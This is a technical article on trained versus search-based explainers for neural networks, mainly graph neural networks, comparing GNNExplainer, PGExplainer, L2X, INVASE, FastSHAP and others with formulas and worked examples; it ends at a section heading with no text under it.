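# Trained and search-based explainers for deep models: what is lost when the explainer is itself a neural network

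## What an explainer does, and what makes it parametric

An explainer takes a trained model, called the *target model*, and one of its inputs, and returns the parts of the input that mattered for the model's prediction. People want explainers because a deep neural network computes its predictions using thousands or millions of fitted weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why an input got a particular label. The explainer does not change the target model's weights.

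Much of the research on explainers concerns graph neural networks (GNNs), which take as input a graph, meaning a set of nodes and the edges that join them. A GNN represents each node as a list of numbers. In each layer, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, and the network uses the combined messages to update the node's numbers. After three layers, those numbers reflect everything within three edges of the node. To label a whole graph, the network pools the numbers of all its nodes and passes the result to a classifier.

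A molecule is a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds. One standard dataset holds 4,337 molecules, each with a label for whether it causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. A GNN that has learned from these data should label 1,3-dinitrobenzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with two nitro groups (NO₂) attached, as mutagenic. An explainer then takes the GNN and the molecule and returns a few atoms and bonds, ideally the nitro groups, which chemists already know to be mutagenic. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, reported that their method picked out nitro groups, amino groups (NH₂) and carbon rings in such molecules. (They call the dataset MUTAG. Other papers keep that name for an older set of 188 molecules and call the large one Mutagenicity, so two figures for "MUTAG" may not be comparable.)

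Many explainers are neural networks trained to produce explanations, and critics object that this replaces one black box with two. The alternative is to test parts of the input on the target model without training an explainer. This often takes longer per explanation and has its own flaws.

### Masks and subgraphs

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Non-parametric Subgraph Matching*, state the task as an optimisation problem. The explainer must find a subgraph of at most *K* nodes on which the target model's output stays as close as possible to its output on the full graph. Without the limit *K*, the explainer could return the full graph, which would match that output exactly.

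An explainer records its choice in a *mask*, with one number for each part of the input. In a discrete mask, every number is 1 (keep) or 0 (hide). A soft mask also allows values in between, so it can be adjusted in small steps. But these values create what *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) calls the "introduced evidence" problem. For example, no molecule has a bond at 0.4 of its strength, and the target model may react to the unusual value itself.

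A subgraph can also be selected either by its nodes or by its edges. A node-induced subgraph contains the chosen nodes and every edge between them, while an edge-induced subgraph contains the chosen edges and their endpoints. *EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows why the choice matters with a triangle of three nodes. If the model relied on only two of the three edges, an explainer that selects nodes cannot return just those two, because choosing all three nodes also includes the third edge.

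### How to score an explanation

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the target model used. Yuan and colleagues stress that this means the features that matter to the model, not to people. If a GNN had learned to spot mutagens from an artifact of how chemists collected the data, a faithful explanation would highlight that artifact, even though a chemist would find the explanation unconvincing.

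The usual measures of faithfulness hide part of the input and watch the prediction. Write $f_y(G)$ for the probability that the target model gives to its original prediction $y$ on graph $G$, and $G_S$ for the explanation. Then

$$\text{Fidelity+} = f_y(G) - f_y(G \setminus G_S), \qquad \text{Fidelity−} = f_y(G) - f_y(G_S).$$

Fidelity+ is the drop in the predicted probability when the explanation is removed, and Fidelity− is the drop when only the explanation is kept, so a good explanation has a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−. Suppose the GNN predicts that dinitrobenzene is mutagenic with probability 0.95, which falls to 0.20 without the nitro groups and 0.90 with the nitro groups alone. Fidelity+ is then 0.75 and Fidelity− is 0.05. Papers report the average over many graphs, and some count changed labels instead of changes in probability. Fidelity− can also be negative. Yuan and colleagues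 measured −0.11 for one explainer on graphs made from tweets, which means that the model on average gave its original prediction a higher probability on the explanation alone than on the whole graph.

Both scores depend on how much of the graph the explainer may keep, and a bigger explanation does not always score better. Lu and colleagues describe a two-class problem in which nitro groups mark one class and carbon rings the other. Removing the nitro groups lowers the probability of the first class, but removing part of the ring as well takes away evidence for the second class, so the probability of the first may rise again. This is why Yuan and colleagues advise comparing explainers at equal *sparsity*, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. A more basic problem is that a molecule with parts removed is an *out-of-distribution* input, unlike anything in the training data.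 A drop in probability may show that the missing part mattered, or only that the model behaves erratically on such inputs.

*Sufficiency* is a coarser relative of Fidelity−. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, define it as the share of graphs for which the explanation alone gets the same label as the full graph:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(G_S^i) = \Phi(G^i)\big],$$

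where $\Phi$ returns the target model's label and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With two classes, an explanation that takes the probability from 0.95 down to 0.55 still counts as a full success, although its Fidelity− is a poor 0.40. Size matters here too. Wu and colleagues ran their own method on synthetic graphs of three classes and recovered the original prediction for 31% of them when the explanation could hold a tenth of the graph, about what guessing would give. At seven tenths of the graph the figure was 97%.

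Synthetic graphs permit a different kind of check, because their makers know where the answer ought to lie. For a dataset named BA-Shapes, Ying and colleagues generated a random graph of 300 nodes and attached 80 small "houses", each a square with a roof, made of five nodes. A node's label depends on whether it sits at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside all of them. *Recall* of the planted motif is the fraction of it that the explanation contains,

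$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|G_S \cap G_S^*|}{|G_S^*|},$$

with $G_S^*$ for the motif. An explainer that returns four of a house's six edges has a recall of two thirds. Strictly, this measures agreement with the person who built the dataset. It says something about faithfulness only if the target model learned to use the houses, and Yuan and colleagues concede that nobody knows this for certain. Lu and colleagues try to close the gap by training their GNNs to near-perfect accuracy first, which makes it likelier that the model relies on the motif but doesn't prove it.

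All of these grade a finished explanation. To decide how much a single part contributed, several explainers borrow the *Shapley value* from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of the predicted class when the model sees only the features in $S$. With $n$ features in all, forming the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

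$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is how much the probability rises when $i$ is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

A model with two features, *a* and *b*, might output 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with *a* alone, 0.3 with *b* alone and 0.9 with both. Adding *a* first raises the output by 0.4, and adding it second raises it by 0.6, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. For *b* the two gains are 0.2 and 0.4, which average to 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Deleting each feature from the full input would instead give them 0.6 and 0.4, a total of 1.0, because the part of the effect that needs both features would count twice. Computing Shapley values exactly this way requires the model's output on every subset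 of features. An average molecule in the Mutagenicity data has about 30 atoms, and 30 atoms have over a billion subsets, so explainers that use the Shapley value on graphs approximate it.

### Where the mask comes from

Explainers that return a mask differ mainly in how they arrive at it.

Some explainers train a network on many inputs before anyone uses it. PGExplainer, from 2020, is the standard example for GNNs. For each edge, it feeds the target model's embeddings of the two endpoints to a small network, the *selector*, which outputs the probability that the edge belongs in the explanation. PGExplainer uses the same selector for every edge of every graph in the dataset. Once the selector is trained, explaining a new graph takes only a quick pass through it.

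GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, fits a mask to one input and has no selector. It starts from the idea of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and looks for the subgraph that has the most of it with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S).$$

The first term, the uncertainty $H(Y)$, is a constant because the target model is fixed. What remains is to find a small subgraph on which the model is as sure as possible. A graph has exponentially many subgraphs, so GNNExplainer doesn't go through them. It gives every edge a strength between 0 and 1 and tunes the strengths by gradient descent, the same method of small downhill steps that trains neural networks. In the version that answers why the model predicted class $y$, the quantity to minimise comes down to

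$$-\log P_\Phi\big(Y = y \mid G = A \odot \sigma(M),\; X\big).$$

Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and $X$ holds the node features. The matrix $M$ is the same size as $A$ and contains the numbers to tune. $\sigma$ maps each of them to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

The procedure begins with random values in $M$. It runs the target model on the weakened graph, computes how the loss would change with each entry of $M$, adjusts the entries a little and repeats. Two penalties keep the total strength low and push each entry towards 0 or 1. At the end it discards the weak edges, and the rest are the explanation. A second mask does the same for node features. The step from whole subgraphs to edge strengths assumes convexity, roughly that the loss has a single valley, and neural networks do not satisfy this assumption.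 Ying and colleagues acknowledge this but report that in practice the descent often ends at a good explanation. The procedure starts again from random values for each new molecule.

Training-free methods fit no parameters. The ones that need the least compute rank the parts of the input by gradient, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each part. Gradients can be misleading where the output has levelled off, because a part may have been decisive even though small changes to it no longer affect the output. The other training-free methods use search. They propose subgraphs, run the target model on each one, score the results and keep the best candidate. SubgraphX, for instance, scores its candidates by an approximate Shapley value.

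### Who counts as parametric

Papers in this field often divide explainers into parametric and non-parametric ones, but they disagree on where to draw the boundary. Wu and colleagues, who propose MatchExplainer, call an explainer non-parametric if it involves no additional trainable model, and their first example of a parametric explainer is GNNExplainer. Yet in the introduction to the same paper, they list mask scores, citing GNNExplainer, among the older techniques they then call non-parametric.

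Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PAGE*, instead classify explainers by whether they treat inputs one by one or collectively, which makes GNNExplainer non-parameterized. Kosan and colleagues separate GNNExplainer from PGExplainer in the same way, but call GNNExplainer transductive, meaning that its result holds only for the input at hand, and PGExplainer inductive. Lu and colleagues classify explainers by whether they require training, and they put GNNExplainer with those that do.

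| Explainer | Fitted component | Wu and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | a network, before use | parametric | parameterized | requires training |
| RG-Explainer | a policy network, before use | — | non-parameterized | requires training |
| GNNExplainer | a mask, anew for each input | parametric | non-parameterized | requires training |
| PGM-Explainer | a Bayesian network, anew for each input | parametric | parameterized | requires training |
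| SubgraphX | none | unclear | non-parameterized | training-free |
| Gradient scores | none | non-parametric | non-parameterized | training-free |

Neither of the two later schemes is quite consistent. Qiu and colleagues class RG-Explainer, which builds explanations with a policy network (a network that learns which step to take next), as non-parameterized, although Lu and colleagues needed about 6,360 seconds to train it before it could explain anything. PGM-Explainer also seems to be in the wrong group, because it fits a new statistical model to each input. Lu and colleagues list GNNExplainer as requiring training, but their timing table gives no training time for it, only 1.44 seconds per explanation. The same table gives training times for PGExplainer, RG-Explainer and one other method.

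From here on, a *trained* or *parametric* explainer has weights fitted on many inputs before use, and a *training-free* or *non-parametric* explainer has no fitted weights of its own. GNNExplainer is neither, because it fits a mask to one input. Statisticians use "non-parametric" differently, for methods that do not commit in advance to a formula with a fixed number of parameters, such as predicting from the nearest examples in the data. In the literature on explainers, it means only that there is no extra trained model. A non-parametric explainer still relies on the target model, with all its parameters, for most of its computation.

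Whether GNNExplainer counts as parametric can change the result of a comparison. Wu and colleagues report, for six existing explainers on their molecule data, how often the explanation recovers the original prediction, averaged over explanation sizes. The four explainers they call parametric average 0.80, and the two gradient methods average 0.78. If GNNExplainer, which scored 0.895, is grouped with the gradient methods instead, as Qiu and colleagues would group it, the averages become 0.77 and 0.82. One dataset and six methods are too few to show which kind is better, but a claim that "parametric explainers" do better or worse is hard to assess without knowing how its author classified GNNExplainer.

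The objections to trained explainers also apply only partly to GNNExplainer. Lu and colleagues' objection that the whole training-requiring group adds a secondary black box fits a selector much better than a mask. Every number that GNNExplainer tunes is the strength of one edge or one feature in the input at hand, and a reader can inspect it directly because no hidden function produces it. Their complaint about inconsistency has more force, because the mask starts from random values and the loss has many local minima, so two runs on the same molecule can return different bonds. GNNExplainer also starts over with each molecule, so it saves none of the computation that a trained selector saves for someone with thousands of predictions to explain.

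## How an explainer network is trained

Developers train a selector like any other neural network, by running it on many inputs, scoring what it returns and adjusting its weights by gradient descent. This is harder than training a classifier for two reasons. First, nobody has a dataset of correct explanations to use as labels, so something else must take their place. Second, a selector either keeps or hides each feature, so a tiny change in its weights usually leaves every choice as it was, and the gradient is zero. Existing designs differ mainly in how they handle these two problems.

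### A selector and a predictor trained together

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced a method known as L2X. It takes an input with $d$ features and returns the $k$ features that reveal most about the target model's output. The user chooses $k$. Like GNNExplainer, L2X maximises the mutual information between the kept part and the prediction, but it looks for one rule $\mathcal{E}$ that covers all inputs:

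$$\max_{\mathcal{E}}\; I(X_S; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S \sim \mathcal{E}(X).$$

Here $X_S$ stands for the selected features and $Y$ for a label drawn from the target model's output probabilities.

Computing this requires the probability of each label given only the selected features. The target model expects a complete input, and averaging its output over every way of filling the gaps would take far too long. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second network, the *predictor*, to estimate the probability. The predictor receives the input with zeros in place of the unselected features and outputs a probability for each class. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

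$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{y} P_m(y \mid X)\,\log g_\alpha\big(V_\theta(X) \odot X,\; y\big)\Big],$$

where $P_m$ is the target model's output on the full input, $V_\theta(X)$ is the selector's mask and $g_\alpha$ is the predictor. Suppose the target model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the predictor outputs 0.5 and 0.5 from the selected features, the sum is −0.69. If it outputs 0.8 and 0.2, the sum rises to −0.36. The highest possible value is −0.33, which requires an exact match. Whatever the predictor's weights are, this objective never exceeds the true mutual information (apart from a constant), so raising it raises a guaranteed minimum.

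The target model supplies the probabilities that the predictor is trained to reproduce, but it never runs on the selected features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this as implicitly training a surrogate for the target model, and adds that the mutual-information interpretation holds only if the surrogate gives the correct probabilities for partial inputs. Joint training also allows the selector to encode the prediction in its choice of features. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) aims to prevent this failure.

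That leaves the problem of the zero gradient. Chen and colleagues replace the hard choice with a soft one known as the *Concrete relaxation*, or Gumbel-softmax. The selector gives each feature a probability $p_i$ of being picked. The procedure draws random noise $G_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, with $u_i$ uniform between 0 and 1, and computes

$$C_i = \frac{\exp\{(\log p_i + G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_{j} \exp\{(\log p_j + G_j)/\tau\}}.$$

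The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights are to a hard choice. If three features have noisy scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4, a temperature of 1 turns them into weights of 0.47, 0.34 and 0.19. At 0.1, the value that Chen and colleagues use, the weights are 0.95, 0.05 and almost 0. The randomness comes entirely from the noise, so the weights vary smoothly with the selector's probabilities and gradients can pass through them. To select $k$ features, the procedure draws $k$ weight vectors and takes each feature's largest weight across them.

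After training, L2X no longer needs the noise or the predictor. The selector scores every feature of an input in one pass and returns the top $k$ features, which may differ between inputs. To test this, Chen and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which the first feature determines whether features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9 produce the label. A single fixed list of important features would be wrong for about half of the inputs.

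A fixed $k$ is awkward when some predictions depend on two features and others on ten. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number vary. Sun and Wang (2022), in *Toward Causal-Aware RL*, who adapt the method to reinforcement learning, write its loss for one input as

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(Y \mid X = x)\,\Big\|\,p\big(Y \mid X^{(S)} = x^{(S)}\big)\Big) + \lambda\,|S(x)|.$$

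The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the label probabilities given the selected features differ from those given the full input. The *sparsity penalty* adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each selected feature.

INVASE estimates the divergence using two networks: a predictor, which receives the masked input, and a baseline, which receives the full one. The estimate is the log of the baseline's probability for the correct label minus the log of the predictor's. Suppose the baseline gives the correct label a probability of 0.90. If the predictor gives it 0.70 from a mask with two features, the estimated divergence is 0.25. With four features, the predictor might give it 0.85, which lowers the divergence to 0.06. The total loss adds $\lambda$ for each selected feature. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the totals are 0.45 and 0.46, so the smaller mask is slightly better. At $\lambda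 = 0.05$ they are 0.35 and 0.26, so the larger mask is better. The size of an explanation depends partly on the developer's choice of $\lambda$. Sun and Wang report that a large $\lambda$ produces a selector that selects no features.

The selector in INVASE outputs a separate probability for each feature and then draws a hard mask of zeros and ones. As *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) points out, a hard draw stops gradients from passing from the predictor back to the selector. INVASE uses a *score-function gradient* instead, a technique from reinforcement learning:

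$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\ell(x,s)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\ell(x,s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s \mid x)$ is the probability of drawing mask $s$, and $\ell$ is the estimated divergence plus the penalty. Each training step draws a mask, measures its loss and makes that mask less likely in proportion to the loss. This lowers the probability of good masks less than that of bad ones, and since the probabilities must sum to 1, good masks become more likely overall. The method needs only the value of the loss, so it works with truly discrete masks. However, the gradient estimate is noisy because a single draw gives little information about the masks that were not drawn. The baseline network reduces this noise by subtracting the part of the loss that comes from the input being hard to classify. Chen and colleagues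 had considered this kind of gradient for L2X but preferred the Concrete relaxation for its lower variance.

The literature survey *INVASE* (2021) gives equations in which the predictor and the baseline learn from the labels in the data, and no existing target model appears in the loss. In this form, INVASE finds features that predict the label, which may not be the features that a deployed model relies on. To explain that model, its developers would have to replace the labels with the model's predictions.

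### PGExplainer

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces PGExplainer, which runs the target model itself on the masked graph during training and has no separate predictor.

It begins by running the trained GNN on every graph in the training set and storing two things: the predictions and the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers with which the GNN represents each node after its last layer. In Luo and colleagues' experiments an embedding holds 20 numbers. To score the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, the selector takes their two embeddings, 40 numbers in all, and passes them through a layer of 64 units to a single output:

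$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_\Psi\big([z_i; z_j]\big).$$

MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, and $\Psi$ denotes its weights. If the GNN labels nodes rather than whole graphs, the selector also takes the embedding of the node whose label is being explained, because an edge may matter for one node's label but not for another's.

The output $\omega_{ij}$ can be any number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts it into the probability of keeping the edge. Luo and colleagues treat each edge as an independent draw, so a graph with $M$ edges needs only $M$ probabilities, not one for each of its $2^M$ edge subsets. Because the draws are independent, they cannot express a rule such as "keep both of these bonds or neither". Luo and colleagues offer an optional penalty that favours connected subgraphs, but do not use it in their main comparison.

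As in L2X, a relaxation makes the draw smooth. For each edge, the procedure draws $\epsilon$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the weight

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right).$$

It then runs the GNN on the graph with these edge weights and compares the new prediction with the original one. Over all graphs $i$, with $K$ draws for each, the main part of the loss is

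$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{c} P_\Phi\big(Y=c \mid G^{(i)}\big)\,\log P_\Phi\big(Y=c \mid \hat G_s^{(i,k)}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the fixed weights of the GNN and $\hat G_s^{(i,k)}$ is the $k$-th weighted version of graph $i$.

The remaining terms of the loss are the same two penalties as in GNNExplainer. The size penalty has a coefficient of 0.05, and the entropy penalty, which discourages in-between weights, has a coefficient of 1.0. Luo and colleagues write the size penalty as $\lVert\Omega\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the $\omega_{ij}$, but describe it as a penalty on edge weights. Shrinking $\omega_{ij}$ to zero gives the edge a probability of one half, whereas shrinking the edge weight to zero removes the edge, so only the description in words matches the goal of a small explanation.

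The selector might give one nitrogen–oxygen bond in dinitrobenzene $\omega = 1.5$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. If the draw is $\epsilon = 0.30$, then $\log 0.30 - \log 0.70 = -0.85$, and adding 1.5 gives 0.65. Luo and colleagues start training at a temperature of 5, where the bond's weight is $\sigma(0.65/5) = 0.53$. At their final temperature of 2 the weight would be 0.58, and at 0.1 it would be 0.999.

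Now suppose the GNN called the full molecule mutagenic with probability 0.95 and gives 0.80 for the weighted version. This molecule's contribution to the main loss is

$$-(0.95 \log 0.80 + 0.05 \log 0.20) = 0.29.$$

If a slightly heavier bond would bring the probability to 0.85, the contribution would fall to 0.25, so gradient descent raises $\omega$. At a temperature of 5, a small increase in $\omega$ raises the bond's weight by about 0.05 times that increase. At a temperature of 0.1, the factor is only 0.015, because the sigmoid has nearly levelled off. Luo and colleagues keep the temperature high because low temperatures, though they produce more discrete masks, can leave the selector with too little gradient to learn from.

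GNNExplainer would change only the number it stores for this bond. PGExplainer stores no such number, so it changes $\Psi$ instead, which also changes the score of every edge, in any molecule, whose endpoints have similar embeddings. Sharing $\Psi$ across molecules lets the selector score molecules it was never trained on, but it also makes this bond's score reflect what worked on average across the training set. Luo and colleagues note that with only one training graph, their method reduces to explaining that graph alone.

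The selector trains for 30 passes over the data. For a new graph, the GNN computes the embeddings, the selector scores all the edges, and the highest-scoring ones form the explanation. Luo and colleagues took the top 10 edges for molecules and as many edges as the planted motif contained for synthetic graphs. This final selection is hard, meaning that each edge is either kept whole or dropped, but the selector trained on soft weights. The GNN's output for the final subgraph may therefore differ from its output for a similar weighted graph. *MPGE* (2026) describes a newer explainer for molecules and, for this reason, evaluates only the final hard subgraph.

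At the temperatures that Luo and colleagues report, PGExplainer's training masks are nearly discrete only for edges with extreme scores. This limits a common claim about the method, made in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026), that its nearly discrete masks ease the problem of "introduced evidence". For the bond above, nine in ten sampled weights fall between 0.43 and 0.71 at a temperature of 5, and between 0.33 and 0.90 at 2. The entropy penalty pushes the selector towards extreme scores, but for much of the training the GNN receives molecules with bonds weighted at around one half.

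The same method works outside graph data. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applies it to transformers, the networks behind language models, to find the internal connections that carry out a given task. The edges are connections between the transformer's components, and masking one replaces its contribution with the value it had on a corrupted prompt. A small network again scores each edge and is trained to keep the output unchanged. This network has to be trained separately for each combination of model and task.

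### FastSHAP

L2X and PGExplainer learn which parts to keep. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network to output a Shapley value for every feature. The obvious labels, exact Shapley values for thousands of inputs, would cost far too much to compute. FastSHAP does without them by using a different characterisation of the Shapley values: they are the numbers whose sums best match the model's output on subsets of features, in the sense of weighted least squares. Its loss is

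$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}\Big[\big(v_{x,y}(s) - v_{x,y}(\mathbf{0}) - s^\top \phi_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $v_{x,y}(s)$ is the output for class $y$ when only the features in subset $s$ are available, $v_{x,y}(\mathbf{0})$ is the output with none, and $s^\top \phi_\theta(x,y)$ adds up the network's values for the features in $s$. The subsets come from a distribution called the *Shapley kernel*,

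$$p(s) \propto \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|s|}\,|s|\,(d-|s|)},$$

which favours very small and very large subsets. With four features, it draws any particular single feature twice as often as any particular pair. There is also a constraint: the values must sum to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.

The two-feature model from the introduction shows that this works. Its output was 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with *a*, 0.3 with *b* and 0.9 with both. The kernel leaves out the empty and the full subset, so only *a* alone and *b* alone remain, with equal weight. The task is to minimise

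$$(0.4 - \phi_a)^2 + (0.2 - \phi_b)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_a + \phi_b = 0.8.$$

Without the constraint, the answer would be 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.2 less than the required total. Adding half of the shortfall to each gives the exact Shapley values, 0.5 and 0.3, without using the Shapley formula.

Kernel SHAP, an earlier method, solves this least-squares problem separately for each input, while FastSHAP trains one network across all inputs. Each training step draws an input, a class and a subset of features, compares the sum of the network's values for that subset with the measured change in output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. A single subset gives a very noisy gradient, so Jethani and colleagues use 32 to 64 subsets per input in their experiments on tabular data and pair each subset with its complement. They prove that a sufficiently flexible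 network with enough data would output exact Shapley values if it reached the lowest possible loss.

That lowest loss is generally not zero. In the two-feature example, the correct values are off by 0.1 on each of the two measurements, because *a* and *b* interact and no pair of fixed values can reproduce all the outputs. So the training loss alone isn't enough to judge how accurate the explanations are. A high loss may be due to a poor explainer network, or only to strong interactions between the target model's features.

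FastSHAP makes the network's values add up to the required total by dividing any difference equally among the features. If the network returned 0.45 for *a* and 0.15 for *b* when the required total was 0.80, each would gain 0.1, giving 0.55 and 0.25. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction always brings the estimates closer to the true Shapley values, unless the total was already right, in which case they don't change.

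Most models cannot make a prediction from a subset of features, so by default FastSHAP trains a surrogate model to supply $v$ before it trains the explainer. The surrogate receives inputs with a special value in place of the hidden features and learns to match the target model's output on the complete input. It resembles the predictor in L2X, but it learns from masks drawn at random, independently of the input, so the mask pattern cannot encode the prediction.

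The surrogate changes what the explanation means. Suppose a loan model uses income and ignores postcode, but postcode is a good predictor of income. The surrogate can predict the model's output from the postcode alone, so the postcode gets credit even though changing it would not change the model's decision. Jethani and colleagues intend this, because they want the values to reflect the information in each feature rather than the terms in the model's formula. Someone checking whether the model uses postcode at all would need a different $v$, which FastSHAP permits.

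The design of the network also limits which explanations it can produce. *GRAIL* (2026) uses FastSHAP's objective to train a convolutional network that explains predictions about time series. This kind of network applies the same small filter at every position, so it cannot tell an early time step from a late one if the values around them are the same. The network learned only the average of its targets until the developers added the position as an extra input.

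### Learning from other explainers, or from the scores

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, do use existing explanations as labels, but select them first. For images, they run 14 standard methods on each input, including gradient methods and Kernel SHAP. For text and tables, they run eight. If several methods return nearly the same explanation, they keep only one, so that a family of similar methods does not dominate. They then score the explanations on ten measures of faithfulness and discard any that falls below a threshold on even one measure. The remaining explanations, paired with their inputs, form the training set. To explain one image classifier, they prepared explanations for 20,000 images.

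The explainer is a transformer that takes the input and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each part, such as an image patch or a word. Its loss combines two terms,

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PC}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LC}}.$$

The *pattern consistency* loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PC}}$ is low when the network's scores resemble the surviving explanations. To compute the *local correlation* loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LC}}$, the procedure removes various subsets of parts from the input and checks whether the resulting changes in the target model's output correlate with the summed scores of the removed parts. The weight $\alpha$ starts near 1 and falls towards 0, so the network first imitates those explanations and later learns from the target model's responses.

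Guo and colleagues found that an explainer network needs both the imitation loss and the local correlation loss. They tested this on retinal scans using the *deletion score*, which is the average probability of the predicted class as the highest-scoring parts of the scan are removed one after another. Lower is better. Training on both losses gave 0.356, compared with 0.463 for imitation alone and 0.830 for local correlation alone. All three versions trained for the same number of passes, so local correlation alone might have done better with more training, but it is evidently a poor starting point.

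Guo and colleagues also argue that a single explanation can be optimal on all ten measures at once. Their proof assumes an explanation whose scores correlate as well as possible with the measured changes for every collection of subsets, but some models have no such explanation. Suppose a model needs at least one of *a* and *b*, and at least one of *c* and *d*. Removing *a* and *b* together ruins the prediction, while removing *a* and *c* does no harm, so *b* must score higher than *c*. But removing *c* and *d* also ruins it, while removing *b* and *d* does no harm, so *c* must score higher than *b*. No set of scores satisfies both conditions, so the ideal that DeepFaith approximates doesn't exist for models with this kind of redundancy. A more practical concern is that Guo and colleagues use the same ten measures to filter the training explanations and to compare DeepFaith with other methods.

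Once trained, DeepFaith explains an input without running the target model. Its explanations therefore stay the same when the target model is updated, until DeepFaith is retrained too.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) drops the labels and trains the explainer on the evaluation scores themselves. Its method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), uses a network that takes an image and a class and scores every pixel. The loss is the deletion score minus the *insertion score*, which is the average probability of the class as pixels are added back to a blank image, highest-scoring first. Both scores depend on the order of the pixels, and sorting blocks gradients just as selection does, so AHA replaces the sort with a smooth approximation. Schinagl and colleagues also sort square regions instead of single pixels because, they argue, a network free to choose individual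 pixels could learn patterns that exploit weaknesses of the target model and change its output without showing what it normally relies on.

AHA can also take a few more gradient steps on just the image it is explaining, which makes it more like GNNExplainer. Three steps raised the insertion score (higher is better) from 0.611 to 0.649 and the time per image from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds.

### What a user can inspect

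| Design | What the explainer network takes in | What it learns from | What judges partial inputs in training | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | the features | the target model's predictions | a predictor, trained alongside | *k* features |
| INVASE | the features | labels in the data | a predictor, trained alongside | any number of features |
| PGExplainer | embeddings of an edge's endpoints | the target model's predictions | the target model | a score per edge |
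| FastSHAP | the features | outputs on random subsets | a surrogate, trained beforehand | a Shapley estimate per feature and class |
| DeepFaith | the input | other methods' explanations, then measured changes in output | the target model | a score per part |
| AHA | an image and a class | deletion and insertion scores | the target model | a score per pixel |

With any of these designs, a user can inspect the mask or the scores and, if the developers publish it, the training objective. The user can also test the result. For L2X, the user can run the target model on the $k$ selected features, with some filler for the rest, and see whether the prediction holds. This is worth doing because L2X's training doesn't include that test. For PGExplainer, the same test on the final hard subgraph gives its Fidelity−. For DeepFaith, the user can compare its scores with those of the methods it learned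 from. For FastSHAP, checking that the values add up to the right total is useless, because the correction forces them to, even if the network has divided the credit badly. Comparing the values for a few inputs with a long run of Kernel SHAP is slower but informative.

None of these tests shows why the explainer network gave a particular input its mask. The training objective doesn't explain this either, because training lowers the average loss over many inputs and guarantees nothing about any one of them. A simple enough explainer might be readable. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) trains a linear estimator that turns a vision-language model's attention patterns into scores for image regions, so a user can see how much each pattern adds to a score. PGExplainer's selector is harder to read because it has a hidden layer. A user who asks why the nitrogen–oxygen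 bond got 1.5 will find only 40 numbers from the GNN's last layer, combined in 64 hidden units. The selector has about 2,700 weights, compared with about 1,100 in the GNN it explains, based on the layer sizes that Luo and colleagues list and counting one weight matrix and one set of biases per layer.

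## How a search-based explainer finds an explanation

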